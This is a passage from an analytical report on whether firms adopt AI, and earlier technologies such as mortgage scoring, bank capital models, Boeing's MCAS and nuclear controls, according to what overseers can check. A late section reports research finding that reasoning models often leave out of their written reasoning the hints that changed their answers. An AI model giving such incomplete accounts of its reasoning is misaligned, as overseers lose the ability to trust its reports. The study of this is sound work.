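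But handling claims and setting rates are different tasks. Claims arrive as photographs, repair estimates and written descriptions, which machine learning handles well and older methods handle badly. Insurers usually set rates from a table of facts about the driver and the car, for which regression already works. Filing a model can also reveal it to competitors, and an insurer may leave its best model out for that reason alone.

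In the US health insurance markets for individuals and small employers, federal law lets premiums vary only with age, location, tobacco use and family size. Insurers in these markets therefore have little use for a complex model of each customer's risk, whether or not they could explain it.

It is also uncertain how much the possible harm differs. A wrongly denied claim can leave someone without a car or unable to pay for treatment, so it would be worrying if firms used opaque AI in claims because nobody had to approve it. But AI that sorts photographs for a claims adjuster has much less power than AI that denies claims. The auto figures are consistent with filing affecting which models firms choose, but they are weaker evidence than the banks' challenger models because the tasks being compared differ so much.

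### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders do not need approval for each lending model, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. Saying that an applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. Although the applicant reads the explanation, the overseer is still the regulator that enforces the law.

A scorecard makes these reasons easy to produce. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender may cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. In this invented example, the lender would cite the short credit history first and the heavy use of credit limits second.

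| Factor | Average points | Applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The method works because a scorecard adds up the points for each factor, so the shortfall on one factor doesn't depend on the others. A tree-based model might, for example, deduct 40 points only from applicants who have both a short history and heavily used credit cards. An applicant with just one of these would lose no points, so neither factor has a shortfall of its own.

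Lenders can instead use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Shapley values, one such method, would split the 40 points by averaging over both orders in which the two factors can be counted. If the short history is counted first, it removes 0 points and the card use then removes 40. In the opposite order, the card use removes 0 and the history removes 40. The average is 20 points for each.

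Both reasons are reasonable, but the equal split doesn't show that the applicant could recover all 40 points by paying down the cards. The result can also depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. The law therefore favors models whose factors are added together, or at least move the score in a consistent direction, though it doesn't require a particular technique.

Some firms have redesigned their models to meet the duty to give reasons. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax introduced a neural network with constraints that let it produce consistent reasons for a score. Other lenders use tree-based models with post-hoc explanations. Because these methods make it easier to combine machine learning with the duty, the duty is now weaker evidence that a lender must choose a scorecard. But *Show your workings*, an undated *Risk.net* article, reported that difficulty in explaining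 models to regulators and senior managers was holding back machine learning in most banks' lending, while AI was spreading in card fraud detection and derivatives pricing.

The rule that lenders must give reasons for a refusal has a clearer safety benefit than many other explanation rules. An applicant who learns that a lender refused them over an unpaid debt can point out that the debt belongs to someone else. Customers get no similar explanation when a fraud model blocks a payment, although they usually notice quickly and can call the bank.

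### Letting banks explain less

*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, proposes making explainability requirements more flexible. It reports that few national authorities have issued specific guidance on managing model risk, and that this guidance tends to focus on models used for regulatory purposes. Many of the guidance documents never mention explainability, but their requirements for documentation, validation, independent review and other controls imply it, and complex AI models would have difficulty meeting those requirements.

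Post-hoc explanations do not fully solve this problem, because they can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. The paper suggests that regulators may need to let banks trade some explainability for better performance, provided they assess the risks properly and have adequate safeguards. For capital models, it suggests that regulators could limit complex AI to certain types of risk and exposure, or impose an *output floor*, a minimum below which the model's result cannot fall.

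For example, suppose the standard percentages would require €100 million of capital, the bank's AI model calculates €60 million, and the floor is 75%. The bank must hold €75 million. The floor lets the supervisor limit the damage from a model that underestimates risk without having to understand every prediction.

This would weaken the incentive to choose a more harmful model because it is easier to explain. However, a capital floor protects the bank's solvency but doesn't help applicants the model wrongly refuses. To know whether the easier explanation was worth the added harm, supervisors would also have to measure how much harm the model's mistakes do, not just count them.

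### Stakes, old data and slow approval

Models that need approval differ from other models in at least three ways that could explain banks' choices without any preference for legibility.

Capital models may carry higher stakes than lending models. A bank that underestimates its capital needs could fail and harm many people who never borrowed from it, so caution about its capital model is reasonable. Yet lending models directly decide whether people get credit, while AFME argued that capital models have no impact on individuals' rights. If only harm to individual borrowers mattered, banks should be more cautious with the lending model. They were more cautious with the capital model, which fits the claim that organizations deploy AI where it is legible to overseers rather than where it is safe, but also fits a concern for the bank's survival. No one has compared the expected harm of the two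 models across everyone they affect.

A lack of old data explains part of the gap. AFME notes that the rules require at least five years of data, and new sources such as transaction records may not go back far enough. One respondent told the EBA that this was why banks used machine learning more often to rank borrowers than to estimate long-run default rates. The explanation is weaker for ranking, which can use shorter histories. It is weaker still where a bank has already tested a machine learning challenger model on the same borrowers.

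The effect of slow approval is harder to separate from the effect of legibility. According to AFME, some banks fully review their models only every three years, and the current rules make it impractical to update them more often than every few years. A bank may therefore still use a regression because it chose it long ago. Delay would also discourage a bank from replacing one regression with a better one, regardless of how easy either is to explain. The fairest comparison would include only banks that were building a new capital model anyway, and would record which techniques they considered and why they rejected the ones they did not use.

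Even allowing for these rival explanations, the bank evidence supports the weak form of the selection claim. Banks used machine learning on similar borrowers where they did not need permission, had a financial reason to use it in capital calculations, and named the difficulty of demonstrating compliance as their main obstacle. The strong form would require evidence that banks chose regression even when they believed machine learning would cause less harm. AFME says that firms may prefer a simpler and more intuitive approach to keep a deep understanding of how they use it, and a bank with that preference may believe the simpler model is safer.

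## What happened when earlier technologies were fitted to what regulators could check?

European banks used simpler techniques where a supervisor had to approve the model, but nobody has measured whether this made anyone safer. There is better evidence on older technologies because their consequences have had time to appear. In US mortgage lending, German banking, the design of the Boeing 737 MAX and American nuclear power, firms adapted a technology, or how they described it, to what outsiders could check, and economists and investigators later studied the risks.

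### Credit scores and the mortgages investors bought

Some of what a mortgage lender can learn about a borrower is *hard information*, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, which fits in a database and which anyone can check later. *Soft information*, such as whether the borrower's job looks secure, takes a loan officer time to gather and is difficult to pass on. In the early 2000s, US lenders increasingly sold their riskier ("subprime") mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities, a practice called securitization. The investors who bought the securities saw only the hard information. Like overseers, they had difficulty judging the lenders' methods from a distance, although they were not overseers in the strict sense because they did not have to approve or answer for those methods.

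The most important piece of hard information was the FICO score, which is between 500 and 800 for nearly all borrowers, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The industry customarily treated borrowers who scored below 620 with caution. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used this custom to study lenders' behavior. A borrower with a score of 621 is practically the same as one with 619. But if investors were more willing to buy the first borrower's loan, the lender had less reason to investigate that borrower, because someone else would probably bear any loss. Loans just above the cutoff should then default more often than those just below it, despite the slightly better scores.

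They estimated the jump at the cutoff with the equation

Y = α + βT + θf(s) + δT·f(s) + ε

Y is the number of loans, or the default rate, at each score. T is 1 for scores of 620 or more and 0 for lower ones, and s is the distance from 620. f(s) is a flexible curve that can take a different shape on each side of 620, and ε is random error. The curves capture the gradual effect of a better score, so β measures only the sudden change at 620.

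The sample covered more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, which did not require borrowers to prove their income, lenders sold about twice as many just above the cutoff of 620 as just below it. About 5% of these loans defaulted within two years, and the rate was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher just above the cutoff than just below. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios hardly changed at the cutoff, so neither can explain the difference.

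Two further tests suggested that lenders had neglected soft information. For loans with full documentation, lenders customarily used a cutoff of 600, and again they sold twice as many loans just above it as just below, but Keys and colleagues found no significant difference in defaults. When the borrower's income was documented, a loan officer's impressions added less. The other test used laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which made rating agencies reluctant to rate securities containing loans from those states. The jumps at 620 shrank while the strict laws were in force and returned after the legislatures relaxed them.

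### A dispute about who drew the line

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders investigated borrowers less carefully above a credit score of 620 but deny that securitization was the reason. Keys and colleagues relied mainly on data that contained only loans that lenders had sold, so they could count those loans but not calculate the share sold. Suppose lenders make 100 loans at 619 and sell 80, and make 200 at 620 and sell 160. The number sold doubles, but lenders have the same 80% chance of passing on the risk at both scores. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept, and found jumps in the number of loans and in defaults at 620 and 660, but no jump in the share sold.

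They trace the cutoffs to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers with credit scores above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Contracts required lenders who sold to the two companies to follow such guidance, and most of the industry used underwriting software that the companies had written, which had the cutoffs built in.

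Bubb and Kaufman also show why a sensible lender might use a cutoff even if it kept every loan. Suppose a loan is for $100, a borrower who defaults repays nothing, and a detailed review costs $2 and catches half of those who would default. Reviewing a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying prevents an expected loss of $2.50, so the lender does it. Reviewing one with a 97% chance prevents only $1.50, so the lender skips it. About 2.6% of the loans made to the first group then default, compared with 3% of those made to the second, so the better borrowers default more often even though the lender has made no mistake. In general, the lender stops reviewing at a repayment probability of 1 − c/s, where c is the cost of the review as a share of the loan and s is the share of future defaulters it catches. In this example, that probability is 96%.

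Keys and colleagues replied that pooling loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with those bought by private firms had hidden the jump in securitization, because these were separate markets. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that the cutoffs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. The state laws restricted risky lending directly, so a change in defaults would not prove that securitization had caused the original gap.

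Bubb and Kaufman are more convincing about the cutoff itself, since an explanation based on the chance of selling a loan needs that chance to change at 620. Their account also reflects better on oversight. Two large buyers set a rule for which loans lenders should examine more closely, and lenders followed it. The rule was legible, and it made lending below 620 safer. But in both accounts, borrowers just above 620 got less scrutiny than those just below it, so an outsider who relied on the score alone would misjudge which loans were riskier.

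### Default models that stopped working

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) adds to the evidence from the cutoff by examining the whole subprime market as the share of loans that lenders sold rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. In a 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues report that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders were apparently basing rates on information that investors could see and giving up on other information.

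This undermined the statistical models that rating agencies and others used to predict defaults. Rajan and colleagues fitted such a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The errors grew as securitization spread. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for those with little documentation, because soft information would have revealed the most about these borrowers. When the researchers repeated the test within the early period, predicting defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

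In 1997, a borrower who got a loan with a credit score of 600 had often also satisfied a loan officer. By 2006, many borrowers with that score had not, but the model treated both groups as equally risky. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A pattern in past data can stop holding when people change their behavior, including in response to the pattern's use.

Falling house prices were another possible explanation for the model's errors on later loans. Even when Rajan and colleagues updated the model each year with new data, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 15.1 percentage points. Adding the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known, cut the error to 6.1 points. Falling prices therefore explain much of the error on 2006 loans, but they cannot explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices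 were rising.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) pose a more serious challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, which tested default models on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The models kept failing when applied to loans from other years, even though private securitization had collapsed by about 2008. They blame changes in the economy, which alter how borrowers' characteristics at the time of the loan relate to what happens to the borrowers later. If they are right, lenders' neglect of soft information may have made the subprime errors worse, but default models would have been unreliable anyway.

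Kiefer and Mayock found this weakness both in logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scoring, and in machine learning. Choosing regression because a supervisor can understand it therefore does not protect a bank against this kind of failure. Regression was easier to make safer in one respect. Training on data from both good and bad economic times generally made it more stable but did little for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

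### German banks and the models that set their capital

In 2007, Germany began to let banks use internal ratings-based models for company loans. Under the older, standard approach, nearly every unsecured company loan carried the same capital charge. Of 1,603 German banks, only 45, mostly large ones, applied to use their own models. They moved their loans one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models, so for several years the same bank had some loans under approved models and others under the standard approach.

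The delay created a natural experiment. Banks had to report a probability of default for both groups of loans, but the estimate affected their capital only where a supervisor had approved the model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with what happened to the borrowers. The table covers loans from the 45 banks between 2008 and 2012.

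| | Loans under approved models | Loans still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |

The *risk weight* is the share of a loan that counts toward the capital calculation. With an 8% requirement, a bank must hold €3.92 of capital against a €100 loan at a weight of 49%, and €4.72 at 59%. The loans under approved models therefore needed less capital, although they defaulted slightly more often.

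Differences between borrowers could explain the averages, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. The banks were all supposed to be estimating the chance that this company would default, yet the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

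Banks underestimated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. For very safe borrowers, a small reduction in predicted risk sharply cuts the capital the formula requires. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks expected 0.06% to default and 0.53% did. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of all these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks than stronger banks did for the same company.

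Banks with approved models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. Within the 45 banks, loans in portfolios under approved models grew by about 8% more than other loans. Large banks thus gained market share while holding less capital against their loans than the regulator had intended.

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio changed status, which supervisors would probably have noticed. The underestimation was worse in loans made after the reform. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavorable soft information, such as doubts about a company's management, once it would raise the capital charge. The cause could also be a "winner's curse", in which each bank wins the most business from companies that its own model rates too favorably, so its new loans turn out worse than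 predicted even if nobody is cheating.

The interest rates make a wholly innocent explanation harder to believe. Banks charged more for the loans that their approved models rated as safer, which suggests that someone in the bank knew these loans were riskier than the models indicated. The researchers had to infer the rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Supervisors did not see the rates. They also examined models one at a time, each with few defaults to judge it by, while the researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of loans.

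The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest. A reviewer who tested only the ranking would have been right to pass them, but would have missed that their risk estimates were too low. This is close to means-ends decoupling, since the banks completed the approval process and their capital still did not match the risk.

The banks' models had thousands of parameters and were much harder to check than a flat charge, so this is not a case of banks choosing a legible technology over a safer one. Behn and colleagues take their findings as support for simpler and more transparent rules that leave banks less discretion. The flat charge had a drawback too, because it encouraged banks to make the riskier loans within each category, which paid more interest for the same capital. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of the extra lending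 against the weaker protection from losses, so the overall effect on the public is unknown.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When an aircraft maker modifies an approved design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concentrates on what has changed rather than starting the certification process again. Pilots who already fly the older version may need only a short course. This gives the maker a reason to present a new feature as a small change to an old one.

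The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was the latest version of an aircraft from the 1960s. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

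Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, uncovered in the congressional investigation, record a concern that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could increase certification and training demands. The proposed solution was to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim, a function that already adjusted the tail on older 737s. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed.

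The minutes are unusually good evidence of motive. In the other cases, researchers have to infer firms' motives, but here employees wrote down that the description of a system would affect how closely the regulator looked at it. However, they had already decided to build the software and were choosing how to describe it. Their concern was also financial, because training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

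The review that followed was fragmented. The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and it first assessed a version of MCAS that would operate only in rare high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

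Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, which was meant to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one, according to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). This design went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

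The majority party's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the committee's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed production pressure, poor technical assumptions and concealment as well as weak oversight. One assumption was that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would deal with a malfunction in time. Boeing had some reason to doubt this, because in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

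A fuller description of MCAS might have led the FAA to ask about the second sensor. But according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. A regulator that yields to a company on questions its own experts understand will not necessarily act on better information.

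Familiar engineering was the safer choice in this case. Aircraft designers have long used two or more sensors so that one can reveal a fault in another, and the version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares readings from two sensors. This comparison is also easy to explain to a regulator. Boeing's original design was therefore both less safe and harder to explain, and the company won approval for it by making the function look more familiar than it was.

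### Analog controls in nuclear plants

Most US nuclear plants began operating between the 1970s and the early 1990s with analog safety controls. In these controls, electrical circuits compare a measurement such as pressure with a fixed limit and shut down the reactor if the measurement crosses it. Other industries moved to digital controls, but most American plants kept their analog ones for decades and searched for spare parts that manufacturers no longer made.

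An inspector can test an analog circuit by feeding it a signal and watching the response. The circuit may drift or wear out, but four separate circuits seldom fail in the same way at the same moment. Software does not wear out, but if four channels run the same program, a mistake in it can make them all fail together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Testing cannot rule it out, because any sizable program can be in more states than anyone could try.

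In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy requiring plants with digital safety systems to assess how those systems could fail and show that they could cope, if necessary with a different kind of backup. The concern was reasonable, but plants could not easily predict how much analysis or backup equipment would satisfy the reviewers, whereas replacing an old analog part with a similar one usually needed no advance approval. The NRC did not approve a complete digital replacement of a US reactor's main protection system until 2010, two years after Duke Energy filed its successful application for the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

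Plant owners also had reasons besides uncertain licensing to delay digital upgrades. The analog systems worked, replacing them could keep a reactor out of service, and an owner who might close a plant in ten years had little reason to spend heavily on it. The history therefore fits a preference for what the regulator could check, but it also fits a wish to save money. The best evidence for the first explanation would be plants that had budgeted for digital systems and dropped them because of the review. A count of operating analog systems does not identify those plants.

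The effect on safety could have gone either way. Digital systems can check themselves continuously and drift less, which reduces both undetected faults and the manual testing in which technicians make mistakes. They also fail in new ways:

- In 1994 engineers at the Turkey Point plant in Florida found that the digital equipment that starts emergency machinery in sequence could ignore a real emergency signal while it was running its automatic self-test.
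- In 2003 a computer worm disabled a digital safety display at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the worm could not affect the analog backup.
- In 2006 operators at Browns Ferry in Alabama had to shut down a reactor by hand after its water circulation pumps failed, probably because of excessive traffic on the plant's control network.

None of these events harmed the public, and nobody can tell from counting them whether analog or digital controls are safer. Serious accidents are too rare for a direct comparison of analog and digital plants. Incident lists are also biased against digital systems, because engineers investigate a novel failure with more interest than another worn-out relay. Keeping analog controls may have made plants more safe or less safe, and the size of the effect is unknown.

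In England, Sizewell B started up in 1995 with a computerized primary protection system and a separate secondary system that did not depend on software. This answered the objection about common-cause failure without requiring inspectors to prove that the program contained no mistakes. Building and maintaining two systems also cost more.

The NRC has since made digital upgrades easier. In 2018 it clarified when plants could install lower-risk digital equipment without prior approval, and in 2023 the commissioners agreed to accept arguments based on the probability and consequences of a common-cause failure. In 2022 the power company Constellation applied to replace several analog safety systems at its two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania with a single digital one. The NRC's changes give researchers a better way to test whether uncertain licensing was the main obstacle than the long delay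 did. If it was, applications should increase at plants of similar age and profitability. If they don't, cost was probably more important.

### How much the cases prove

| Case | What outsiders could check | What firms did | What happened to risk | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Credit scores and loan terms | Relied less on information that investors could not see | Defaults exceeded the models' predictions | Natural experiment at 620, with a disputed cause; comparison over time for the default models |
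| German bank capital | Documents and tests for each model | Reported lower risk where it reduced capital | Less capital for loans that were at least as risky | Natural experiment |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Declared differences from earlier 737s | Presented MCAS as part of an existing function | Two crashes and 346 deaths | Single history, with documents on motive |
| US nuclear controls | Analog circuits | Kept them for decades | Unknown | Single history |

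The German study is the strongest evidence of cause and effect because it compares estimates for the same company in the same year. Boeing's minutes are better evidence of what people intended, but a single aircraft program cannot show how often firms behave this way. Investigators study aircraft that crash, so a manufacturer that described a harmless feature in the same way would not have faced a congressional inquiry.

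The mortgage case is the most relevant of the four to the selection claim. If Rajan and colleagues are right, lenders gave up a method that reduced defaults because buyers could not see its results. This resembles the strong form of the claim, in which legibility outweighs risk. But the lenders also saved the cost of the loan officers' time and passed on the losses. Selling a loan reduces q, the share of the harm that falls on the firm in the manager's choice described earlier, so lenders might have investigated less even if investors had demanded no particular kind of information.

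Of these firms, only the nuclear plants clearly kept a more legible technology over a less legible one, and nobody knows whether that choice did harm. In Germany and at Boeing, the trouble came from firms' accounts of their systems. Overseers relied on the German banks' estimates and on Boeing's description of MCAS, both of which understated a risk.

AI in lending closely resembles the first two cases, since it uses the same kinds of data to make the same predictions. A bank that rates the materiality of its own AI uses has an incentive to rate them low, like the German banks' incentive, because a lower rating brings a lighter review. The incentive is probably weaker, since a lower rating does not directly save billions of euros of capital. A comparable test would check whether firms rate the same supplier's product lower where a lower rating reduces scrutiny.

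The closest AI parallel to the Boeing case is an update to an existing product. A firm could register an AI agent as a new feature of a chatbot that its risk committee has already approved, even though the agent can make refunds as well as answer questions. The committee would then review it as a small change to a familiar product. However, failures are easier to detect and investigate in aviation than in most uses of AI. Crashes are impossible to overlook, and flight recorders help investigators find the cause, but when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may simply give up.

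Unlike most AI, nuclear software follows fixed rules written by engineers, who can say what it should do in each situation. A language model has no such specification, and its supplier may replace it several times a year, so the argument for a familiar backup is stronger for AI. A bank could let an opaque agent propose payments and have a short, conventional program block any payment above £100 or to a new account. Overseers could check the program line by line, and the limit would hold even if no one understood the agent.

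## Is an AI use that can be explained also a safer one?

A bank that always picks the AI uses its directors find easiest to understand may still choose safe ones, if legible uses tend to be safe. How much safety it gives up depends on how closely legibility and safety are correlated.

### What choosing by legibility costs

Suppose the bank has a long list of possible AI uses and scores each one for legibility (L) and safety (S). Both scores are on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that together they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation r. If r is 1, the two scores rank the uses identically. If r is 0, knowing that a use is legible tells the bank nothing about its safety, and if r is negative, legible uses tend to be more harmful. Under these assumptions,

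S = rL + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z stands for everything that affects safety but is unrelated to legibility, and averages 0.

The bank now adopts the most legible 20% of the list, those uses with L above 0.84. The average of a standard normal variable above a cutoff c is φ(c)/(1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of cases above it. The adopted uses therefore have an average L of 0.28/0.20 = 1.40. Their Z still averages 0 because the bank did not select on it, so their average safety is 1.40r.

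| r | Average safety of the adopted uses, in standard deviations | Share of adopted uses that are less safe than the list's average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.42 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0% |

A bank that could choose AI uses directly by their safety would get 1.40. If r is 0.3, choosing by legibility gets less than a third of that, and if r is negative, the bank would do better choosing at random.

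The formula assumes that a bank considers only legibility, which is more extreme than the selection claim. It also assumes that average safety rises linearly with legibility. The normal distribution is the least realistic assumption, because a few uses may cause most of the harm. A bank could adopt nineteen harmless tools for routing forms and one disastrous loan model, and its average safety score would still look fine.

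Nobody appears to have measured r, the correlation between legibility and safety, for firms' AI uses. The correlation also depends on what a bank compares. Comparing models that score the same loans might show a strong link, while comparing loan models with complaint summarizers might show none. Most of the evidence comes from models that do the same job.

### Simple models that match complex ones

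Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a well-known case that legible models are safer. She argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or number of past arrests. She therefore calls the common assumption that a model has to be complicated to be accurate a myth, at least for such data. If so, the legible model is the safer choice, because people can find its mistakes.

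Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair notes and accounting records on cables that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and trying again.

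Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes was equally accurate. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it at once in a three-rule model.

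Later tests partly support her claim. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost scored 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 there, so much of the gap came from using the wrong simple model. However, the tree may be too large to read easily.

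A bigger comparison is less favorable to simple models. *TabAbax* (2026) reports October 2026 rankings by improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. On classification tasks, improvability averaged 31% for linear models and 21% for CatBoost, another method that combines trees. The leading methods are now foundation models for tables, which are even harder to read than combined trees.

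Some nonlinear models are also readable. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so an analyst can look at the curve for income and see where it does something odd. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, such as the size of a loss. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset gave little guidance on which to choose. The study compared these methods only with one another, so its results do not show how much accuracy a bank loses by insisting on a readable model.

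The bank can test this on its own data by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors on cases not used to train either one. If the readable model is nearly as accurate, Rudin's argument applies, and choosing it probably makes customers safer. If it makes twice as many mistakes, the bank would have to catch many of them before fewer errors reached customers than with the other model.

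Familiarity is another reason to expect a positive r. A supervisor who has examined hundreds of scorecards knows to ask whether the data include a recession, but nobody has an equally good list of questions for AI agents. Knowing about a weakness does not remove it, though. Logistic regression has been standard in credit scoring for decades, and it still predicted mortgage defaults badly when the economy changed.

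### Different jobs, different stakes

The discussion so far concerns the choice between models for one job. Firms also choose which jobs to give AI, and the uses that overseers understand best may be the ones that can do the most damage. Regulators learned to examine loan decisions and insurance prices because mistakes in them hurt people, and overseers may have built their best tools for the uses with the highest stakes.

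Some invented figures, which extend the earlier example of the loan model and the complaint summarizer, show how both patterns can hold at once.

| Job | Legible version: expected harm | Obscure version: expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring loan applications | £30,000 | £35,000 |
| Handling complaints | £4,000 | £5,000 |

In each row, the legible version is safer, but the legible loan model is still far more harmful than the obscure complaint summarizer.

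Researchers who measured r, the correlation between legibility and safety, from the AI that firms already run would probably underestimate it. If a risk committee approves any use that is either very clear or very safe, it rejects the uses that are both obscure and dangerous, which would have been evidence that legibility and safety go together. The obscure uses it approves are all very safe, so legibility looks like a weaker sign of safety than it is. A fair estimate would also need the rejected proposals.

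A reasonable guess is that the correlation (r) between explainability and safety is moderately positive among models that do the same job with the same table of data, and close to zero across different jobs. The estimate for different jobs is based on reasoning about stakes, not measurements.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

A bank can keep a complex model and explain its outputs afterward, but these post-hoc explanations can be wrong about what the model relies on. A newer form of this problem arises with reasoning models, which are language models that write out steps before they answer. An overseer may treat these steps as the reasons for the answer even when they are not.

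In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers in their written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so greater detail was not a sign that the reasoning was complete.

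Both models are from early 2025, and newer ones may give fuller reasons. The test also used planted hints, which are easier to trace than the influences on an ordinary business decision. Still, an insurer should be careful with a claims agent that writes a page about the terms of the policy. Staff can learn from an obvious mistake on the page, but the customer's neighborhood may have affected the decision even if the page doesn't mention it.

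### Audits aimed at a suspected harm

Regulators who distrust explanations could require firms to use simple models. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when this is a good rule and when it needlessly reduces accuracy.

They start from a conflict of interest between a lender and its regulator. The lender wants the credit score that best predicts repayment. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also something else, such as a small gap between the scores of minority and other applicants, or good predictions in a recession. The lender can build a model with hundreds of variables, which is too complex for the regulator to understand. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables.

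The regulator has two options. It can allow only simple models, which it can read completely and therefore control completely. Or it can allow any model whose summary has the coefficients it asks for. Under the second option, the lender obeys wherever the regulator can see and pleases itself elsewhere, so the final score is

f̂(x) = x_S′β + u(x)

Here x_S is the list of variables in the summary, β is the set of coefficients the regulator demands, and u(x) is the part of the lender's preferred model the summary misses.

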